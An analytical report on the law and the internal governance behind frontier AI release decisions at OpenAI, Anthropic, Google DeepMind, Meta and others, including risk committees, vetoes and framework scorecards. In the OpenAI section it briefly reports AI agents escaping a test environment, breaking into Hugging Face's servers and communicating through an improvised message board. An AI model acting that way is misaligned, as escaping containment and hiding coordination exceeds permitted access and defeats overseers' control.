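The directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, so someone injured in an AI-assisted attack cannot sue them for breaching the oversight duty. Victims could sue the company under ordinary liability law, but its owners can lose no more than the company is worth.

Oversight claims are normally derivative: shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The $237.5 million settlement in the first Boeing case, for example, went to Boeing. Because the board normally decides whether the company sues, shareholders must first ask it to sue or show that asking would be futile, for instance because most directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. The second Boeing case failed at this step. Shareholders usually look for evidence in board minutes and papers, which they have a legal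 right to inspect, so the lack of any record that the board discussed safety is useful evidence for them.

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. In the earlier example of a model that might do $600 billion of harm, waiting three months cost the owners $0.2 billion on average and left everyone combined $4.8 billion better off. The directors of a public benefit corporation could choose to wait and openly cite public safety as their reason. An ordinary company's board might also wait, but would be wise to explain how the delay served shareholders in the long run, perhaps by protecting the company's reputation.

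The law more clearly permits this choice than requires it. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A decision to release immediately would often meet that standard too.

The public also cannot enforce the balance. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing duty. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At a listed company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, so the $2 million threshold makes a lawsuit feasible. But few shareholders may want the company to give up profit for strangers' safety. OpenAI also has agreements with two state attorneys general, who do not need to own shares.

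### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion of damage.

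The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure people follow the framework. The law leaves the choice of practices to the company, so a developer could comply by giving its chief executive the final decision and describing that arrangement accurately.

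SB 53 is more specific about how safety concerns must reach directors. A large developer must let employees who work on catastrophic risk report concerns anonymously, and must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. Directors who receive such a report cannot easily claim later that they were unaware of the concern. The company may not retaliate against these employees for reporting serious dangers, and it must notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only California's attorney general can enforce the rules on frameworks and incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is small compared with the $3 billion a release might earn in the earlier example, but directors could also lose the protection of the business judgment rule for a knowing violation.

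New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that large developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's. A risk officer who objects to a release on legal grounds would therefore usually have to point to a broken procedure or promise, whereas under the original bill the officer could have argued that the release itself was illegal because it was too dangerous.

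Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Such an audit does part of the job of the third line, internal audit, and may expose a risk function that exists only on paper. But annual audits are too infrequent to check each release, because a developer may launch several models between audits.

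### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be in this category unless its developer shows otherwise. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security. The Act does not specify how a company should divide this work among its staff.

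The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they are obeying the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies in some other way. The Code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, describes four responsibilities that closely match the three lines model and the board above it.

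| Responsibility under the Code | Who would hold it at a large developer | Equivalent in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the directors who supervise management, or another independent body | The board |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | A senior executive, such as a chief risk officer | Second line |
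| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Third line |

The executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also run research, product development or another core activity that creates the risk, so a head of research could not also serve as chief risk officer. A developer that adopts the whole arrangement can presume it has met this part of the Code, though it may choose another arrangement that suits its structure. Smaller companies can use simpler versions.

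The Code also asks developers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, a chief risk officer could not repeat the product team's tests. Staff should be able to challenge decisions about risk, and their incentives should not reward excessive risk-taking.

The Code's closest equivalent to a veto is its rule on accepting risk. A developer must set criteria in advance for judging whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and may proceed with development, release or use only if it determines that they are. If they are not, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. Its report to the EU's AI Office must justify the conclusion and describe how the company reached its decision. But the Code does not specify who decides whether the risks are acceptable, so the chief executive could do so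 over the written objection of the executive in charge of monitoring, provided the company could defend the result.

### Could a company adopt a veto anyway?

Delaware law, the three state statutes, the AI Act and the Code neither require nor forbid a risk officer with a veto. Delaware companies must operate under the direction of their boards, and a board may give an officer the power to stop a release while keeping the right to reverse the decision. A veto that the board could not override would be legally harder to create and would probably need a provision in the company's charter.

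A developer could strengthen a risk officer's veto by writing it into its published framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so a chief executive who released a model without the risk officer's consent could put the company in breach of California law. Directors who knowingly allowed this would have trouble defending it as a business judgement. They could change the framework first, but the company would have to publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. This gives developers some reason to keep their promises vague, because promising a veto exposes them to a legal risk that less specific competitors avoid.

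### When the government blocks a release

A government can also stop a release that the company's directors have approved. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

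The United States has no comparable statute, but its government has used export controls, which are rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, to force a company to withdraw AI models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, the Commerce Department made the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could comply because it hosted the models, and it restored access on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

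An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result was a licensing system in practice. A developer can't easily plan for such a system, because its risk function has no published standard for what would satisfy the government.

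## Who decides on release at the leading AI companies?

At the leading AI companies, specialists assess a finished model and senior executives decide whether to release it. The companies differ most in who can overrule those executives. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt a release. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. At Meta, the chief executive also controls the votes that elect the directors.

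### OpenAI's route from test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's procedure in more detail than most rivals describe theirs. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using this version in September 2026, when it rated its model Astra "Critical" for hacking ability.

Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains.

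Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. After reading the first, the group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. After reading the second, it can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

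The group has no veto. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. Under the framework, the chief executive can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a launch by failing to reach a view. The chief executive or designee also chooses the group's chair, who has the final say within the group, and appoints its members for a year at a time, so a member who objected too often could lose the seat within months.

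Other employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it harder to overrule the group in secret. But OpenAI may withhold sensitive details.

The group's formal remit covers only biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research, and only where the harm would be on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California's legal threshold for a catastrophic risk is far lower.

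It is also unclear who now writes OpenAI's assessments. In 2023 the company gave the technical work to a specialist Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The advisory group depends on whoever does the technical work, because it mostly judges a model from written reports.

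OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, relied less on judgement. OpenAI rated the risk that remained after safeguards on a four-level scale. It could release only models that scored "medium" or below, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Company leaders made the decisions and the board had a veto, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023).

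The 2025 version dropped the "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI also stopped rerunning its capability tests on the safeguarded model, a method it now calls flawed, and began assessing each safeguard separately. The new method may well be more accurate, but blocking a release now requires someone to decide that the safeguards are not good enough. Under the old rule, a bad score could block a release even if nobody objected.

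### The committee that can halt a release

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation that runs OpenAI's business. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fuller list, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises a similar one.

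The most important commitment for release decisions gives the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, the power to require the company to add safeguards or halt a release. The committee can do this even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

The company also agreed to a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. Under the earlier Preparedness Framework, the committee reviews decisions and the board reverses them where necessary. An approval right is stronger than a power to reverse because the company needs the committee's approval before it acts. With only a power to reverse, the committee would have to discover a mistake in time to correct it, which might be impossible after an open-weight release.

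Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the committee then had four members, and that the three besides Kolter also sat on the company's board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee in 2024. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's concerns included the effect of chatbots on people's mental health, so it considers a wider range of harms than the advisory group.

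The company's charter also requires its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most work) benefits all of humanity. The directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests on these issues. If delaying a release would make the public safer but cost shareholders money, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would weigh the safety benefit against the cost, while OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the cost.

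A director could use the clause to argue for an early release, on the grounds that giving scientists a better tool sooner serves humanity. The clause is also addressed to directors, but the chief executive makes the first decision on a release. Altman is both a director and the chief executive, and it is not obvious that the clause binds him when he approves a launch as an executive.

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The other shareholders can also remove directors, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out, but this takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could use this power against directors they considered too cautious, but the nonprofit would choose the replacements.

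OpenAI must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission or gives up its sole right to appoint directors.

### How OpenAI's committee has worked

When O'Brien asked in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, Kolter declined to answer. In 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions and requests for data had held up a model on many other occasions. He said the company had not resisted.

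Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had criticised the restructuring, welcomed this testimony in a September review of how the agreements were working, but doubted that the committee could oversee the company properly. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that they had their own staff. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money but had not appointed a chief executive.

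The coalition also complained that outsiders can't tell which decisions need the committee's approval. OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that define the committee's powers. Launching a new model presumably counts as a safety and security matter, but resuming an internal test after a fault might not.

That second kind of decision mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Nobody had yet decided to release the model, so the power to block releases would not have helped on its own. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee its investigation, but not whether the committee knew about earlier signs of trouble, including agents in separate tests communicating through an improvised message board.

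Most of the nonprofit's directors also have divided loyalties because they sit on the company's board. The agreements set a one-year deadline for adding a second director who served only the nonprofit. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, filled that position on 9 September 2026. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreements, his appointment left nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors on both boards. Those nine must attend annual training on their separate duties, which may help them recognise a conflict but doesn't remove it.

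The nonprofit has a financial interest too. It owned about 26% of the company at the restructuring and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this interest would tempt the committee to favour speed. The charter clause forbids the directors from acting on that temptation, but nobody can observe their motives.

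The coalition also found that OpenAI's written rules were out of date. OpenAI had promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but 17 months after the last update, the framework still did not mention the new corporate structure or the committee's power to halt a release. It also did not specify what safeguards a "Critical" model would need, although OpenAI had just put Astra in that category. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

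OpenAI has a second document for legal purposes, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says some of its practices go beyond what the law requires. Not For Private Gain objects that the legal document is weaker. For example, it does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient.

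The difference matters because California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. If that requirement applies only to the legal document, OpenAI could probably bypass its advisory group without breaking the law. The agreements with the attorneys general protect the nonprofit committee separately.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The defendants include the nonprofit as well as the company, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, so the case may never test the committee's approval right. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court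 has ruled on the claims.

### Anthropic's policy and the people who apply it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's safety framework. The version that took effect on 8 July relies on Risk Reports, which describe what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains overall. In each report, Anthropic must also explain whether it believes the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. It publishes the reports with some details removed.

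Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model had reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in the 2026 policy as similar to the earlier ones.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. In 2025 the officer's duties included approving relevant decisions to train or release a model and reporting serious breaches to the board. If the chief executive and the officer must both agree, the officer has something close to a veto. But the officer is not independent of the people who build the models. Jared Kaplan, who took over the role in October 2024, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. His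 predecessor, Sam McCandlish, was another co-founder.

The standard they apply has changed more than the procedure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company, whatever other developers did, not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with two lists: measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, and stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

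Anthropic argues that one company's pause could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the most careless would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The argument is reasonable, but it gives the people who approve releases much more freedom. A risk officer could once have blocked a model by showing that it exceeded the acceptable risk, but management can now answer that a rival's model is just as dangerous.

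Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI's framework has a comparable exception but does not require a special vote. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

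Outside reviewers have a growing role at Anthropic. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to AI Safety Verified's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). The policy also calls for external review once Anthropic's models can replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Reviewers must be expert, candid and disinterested. A critical review would give the trustees an assessment that management had not written, but it would not itself stop a release.

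### The trust and the founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect the public's interests inside Anthropic. It began with five trustees from fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and the trustees choose their own successors. Its main power is to elect directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it expected the trust to elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust now elects a majority.

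Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes the terms on which Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. The trustees may not directly own the company's shares. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of a board majority. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing this vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

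The trustees usually can't block a release themselves, even if they consider the model reckless. Their approval is required only when the decision to release relies on marginal risk. In other cases, they would have to persuade the directors they elected, who could overrule the chief executive or appoint a new one. That takes longer than a vote by OpenAI's committee, which can halt a release directly.

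Anthropic's trust does not share OpenAI's problem of overlapping boards. A trustee with no shares has less reason to care about the profits from a launch than a nonprofit director who also sits on the company's board. But the directors whom the trustees elect must still balance shareholders' interests with Anthropic's public purpose. They have no equivalent of OpenAI's rule that directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions.

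Ordinary shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders. This protects the company from investors who want faster releases, but it also means shareholders could not restrain founders who became careless. The trust is the main internal check on the founders. Its power has no end date, but its terms can be amended, so its independence depends partly on who can amend them.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation with no trust or nonprofit above it. Negotiations to give DeepMind more legal independence ended in 2021 without an agreement.

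The team that builds a Gemini model at Google evaluates it during development, and a separate group then runs what Google calls assurance evaluations. This group gives the builders only its general findings and keeps the test questions secret, so the builders can't train the model to pass. The results go to the Responsibility and Safety Council, a group of senior staff that reviews models before release. Its co-chairs in 2025 were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president for responsibility.

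If a model reaches one of the critical capability levels in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company prepares a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are good enough. General release is allowed only after an appropriate governance body finds the case adequate. The framework has named three such bodies: the Responsibility and Safety Council; the AGI Safety Council, which focuses on extreme risks and is led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg; and a Trust and Compliance Council for all of Google.

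Google requires a body's approval, which on paper is a stronger check than the advice OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives. But Google has not specified which body makes the final decision on a given model or what happens if two of them disagree. All three are made up of Google employees, so a senior enough executive could presumably overrule them. Google DeepMind (2025) said it would make "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", and in April 2026 it added a new set of capability levels to track, but neither change identifies the person who accepts the risk.

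Like any board, Alphabet's could reverse a release. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, sit on the board and together hold about half the shareholders' votes, because their shares carry ten votes each.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three ultimately resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. If so, Google's lack of a special structure matters little. Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's committee delayed models is some evidence against the strongest version of this view. But the length and cost of those delays are not public, so OpenAI may have accepted them because they cost it little.

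### Meta

Zuckerberg made the decision to release Llama 2 himself, but Meta's 2025 framework described a more formal process. The research or product team assesses the residual risk, and reviewers from several fields examine the assessment where necessary. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires further safeguards. The board had no stated role in this process.

Zuckerberg promised in August 2026 that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases meet them, Axios reported. Having the board approve the criteria should make it harder for a product team to change them just before a launch. It is less clear whether the board would review a model before or after its launch. A review beforehand could stop a dangerous model, but once Meta had published the weights, a review could only improve the next decision. Zuckerberg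 also did not say that a failed review would block a release.

Zuckerberg also has more power over the board than it has over him. He chairs it and holds about 60% of the shareholder votes, although he owns a much smaller share of the company, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can therefore decide who becomes a director. Even if the board voted to block a launch, he could replace the directors who insisted on it at the next election.

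Anthropic's founders also control most shareholder votes, but they do not control the election of most directors. A director elected by the trust does not depend on the founders for re-election and so can oppose the founders on a release.

Even so, Meta's directors may affect release decisions. If the board found in writing that a model failed its criteria and the company released it anyway, that finding could expose the directors to an oversight claim. Directors who stay would still face that risk if Zuckerberg replaced others on the board, as he has the power to do.

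### Microsoft, xAI and Z.ai

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on release. They first receive the test results and a recommendation, which must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A board committee oversees responsible AI more generally. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its directors are freer to disagree with the chief executive than Meta's are.

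xAI, the developer founded by Elon Musk, published a *Risk Management Framework* in August 2025. It provides for "risk owners", employees responsible for reducing particular risks, but no separate committee whose approval a launch needs. In the three lines model, that describes a first line without a second. Musk has controlled the company since he founded it, so an employee who wanted to stop a release would have to convince him or someone who reports to him.

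Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, was one of the companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, under its former name, Zhipu AI. METR did not list it among the twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. Without a framework, outsiders can't tell who inside Z.ai assesses a model or approves its release.

The Chinese government has a say in some releases. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. These rules mostly cover content, including political content, and apply to services in China, so they are a weaker check on weights that people download in other countries.

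### Advisers, deciders and those who can reverse a release

The table shows who decides on release at each company as of late 2026, based on what the companies have made public. For Anthropic, it lists the decision-maker given in the company's 2025 policy.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Who chooses the body that can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release directly | The nonprofit's board |
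| Anthropic | Staff who prepare the assessments, with outside reviewers in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the trust must also approve decisions that rely on marginal risk | The trust elects a majority of the board |
| Google DeepMind | Evaluators outside the model team | One of three internal councils, if the model reaches a critical level | Senior executives, presumably, and Alphabet's board | Shareholders, with about half the votes held by two founders |
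| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers where needed | A leadership team under Zuckerberg | The board, which approves the criteria and reviews releases | Zuckerberg, through his majority of votes |
| Microsoft | Staff who test the model and write the recommendation | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The chief executive and the board | Shareholders, none of whom has control |
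| xAI | Employees responsible for particular risks | Management under Musk | No separate body named | Not applicable |
| Z.ai | Not published | Not published | The company's board; Chinese regulators for public services in China | Shareholders for the board; the state for the regulators |

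## How far do these arrangements depart from standard practice?

Most leading AI companies have written rules for release decisions, much as banks do, but few give an independent risk function, a chief risk officer or internal auditors any part in those decisions. They also don't state how much risk they will accept, and several allow themselves to relax their safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without any. But they publish more about their safety rules and test results than ordinary companies usually do.

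### Scoring the safety frameworks

The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies, from the leading developers to smaller ones such as Cohere in Canada and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from Campos and colleagues' adaptation of practices in other high-risk industries.

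The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides, who challenges and who audits. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the practice, 50% if it described the practice but left important gaps, and 100% if its approach was exemplary. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

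Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. The median governance score was 20%, with Anthropic highest at 49% and Google DeepMind at 12%. Companies explained how they make decisions much better than they explained who checks those decisions.

| Practice | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75% (six companies) | Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% |
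| Chief risk officer or similar | Anthropic, 75% | Three scored 25%, eight scored 0% |
| Central risk function | NVIDIA, 50% | Naver scored 25%, Magic 10%, nine scored 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven scored 0% |
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic scored 25%, nine scored 10% or less |

The third row is the most relevant to a veto. Stelling and colleagues found no company with an established function that coordinates all its AI risk management. NVIDIA came closest because it mentions teams with authority to intervene, but it does not define their roles. Most of these companies would therefore have to create a risk function, or at least define one, before they could give it the power to block a release.

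Even Anthropic's high score for a risk officer is in doubt, because the researchers could not tell whether its Responsible Scaling Officer belongs to the first line or the second. Since the officer approves releases, the role seems to fit the first line better.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best performer on every criterion. It would reach 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%, but only 39% on risk analysis, which includes setting tolerances. They suggest that companies could copy good governance from banks and other industries but have chosen not to, while good methods of measuring AI risk may not exist yet. If so, companies have less excuse for lacking a risk officer than for lacking a precise tolerance.

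Others had already proposed borrowing these practices. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. On average, they agreed with all 50 statements about what the laboratories should do, including that a laboratory should have a chief risk officer, an internal audit function and a board risk committee. Agreement was highest, at 98%, for practices such as assessing risks before release and red teaming. Companies have since adopted such testing much more widely than they have appointed chief risk officers. The survey recorded the opinions of people the researchers had chosen to invite and did not test whether any of these practices work.

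### How much the scores can tell

SaferAI scored companies' documents rather than their conduct. It gave Amazon a zero for internal audit because Amazon's framework gives internal auditors no stated role in AI safety, although large technology companies have long had such auditors. A company can also promise more than it does. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, although it had promised to share its results.

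A company also gets credit in the scores for having a process, even if the process is poor. It could score well by promising outside audits and then hire auditors who lack the skill or independence to find problems.

Three of the six people who wrote the study had helped write the benchmark, and they describe it as an aspiration. They did not score a bank or a drug company against it, so nobody knows whether an ordinary company would reach 75%, or even 50%. The comparison with standard practice is firmer for particular posts and committees, because under European banking rules every bank should have a risk function and internal auditors.

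SaferAI's role in writing G42's framework, which came third overall, further weakens the 75% figure. G42 was the only company with a full risk committee of senior managers, and it had the highest score for external audit, so its framework helped raise the standard that the others failed to meet. Companies far from the frontier may also find strict promises easy to make, because they may never build a model that triggers them.

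Companies' rankings depend on what evidence assessors count. An assessment of written commitments gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, partly because Google DeepMind used more phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### Newer ratings

Several of the frameworks have changed since SaferAI scored them. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and Google DeepMind and Meta issued new versions in April. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, took these changes into account in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The table compares their grades for five companies with those in the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025).

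| Company | Safety framework, December 2025 | Safety framework, July 2026 | Governance, December 2025 | Governance, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C− | C− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ | D | D | F |

These grades are only a rough guide to the strength of a company's risk function. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the other concerns the company's legal structure. The framework grades use SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so the two assessments are not independent. Anthropic's framework grade rose even though the company had withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally, a change that one reviewer thought had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The reviewers credited the company for detailed definitions and for commissioning outside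 reviews.

Google DeepMind's April framework still had no executive risk officer, no internal or external audit and no named board committee. An earlier version named the three councils that might approve a release, but Stelling and colleagues found that Google replaced the names with "appropriate governance function" in 2025. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which of Google's internal bodies, if any, can stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

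Meta's April document, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of control over AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, it makes the chief AI officer responsible for approving releases, whereas the 2025 version referred to a leadership team. A Director of Alignment and Risk runs the assessments, and Meta promises the director enough staff, money and computing power. But the director reports to the chief AI officer, and the framework describes no direct route to the board like the one a bank's head of risk has.

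Anthropic now commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewers do not judge whether its decisions were right. For example, they could confirm that the correct people had signed a Risk Report without asking whether the model was too dangerous to release.

### Limits without numbers

Stelling and colleagues found no framework that defined a risk tolerance by both probability and severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. Meta scored highest for setting a tolerance, at only 22%, because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent in each area of risk.

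Some companies state how severe the harm they are trying to prevent is. OpenAI does so in numbers, but has not published the probability of such harm that it would accept. xAI's framework covers a "non-trivial" risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for legal purposes, covers "foreseeable and material" risks of harm on roughly the scale set by California's law.

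That law uses the same words and does not set a percentage for "material". If one developer considers a yearly chance of 0.1% material and another ignores anything below 5%, they could publish the same sentence while accepting risks that differ by a factor of 50.

Companies do use numbers elsewhere. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Meta uses scores on hacking tests to help decide whether a model is high risk, although it has disclosed no equivalent scores for chemical and biological weapons. These numbers measure what a model can do, not how much harm the company would accept. None of the twelve companies set a clear numerical standard for safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed.

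Even an imperfect number lets outsiders see when a company changes its standard, although caution about numbers is reasonable because estimates of rare disasters are unreliable and a precise promise is easier to break. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final version in August omitted them, which outsiders could notice only because they had seen the draft.

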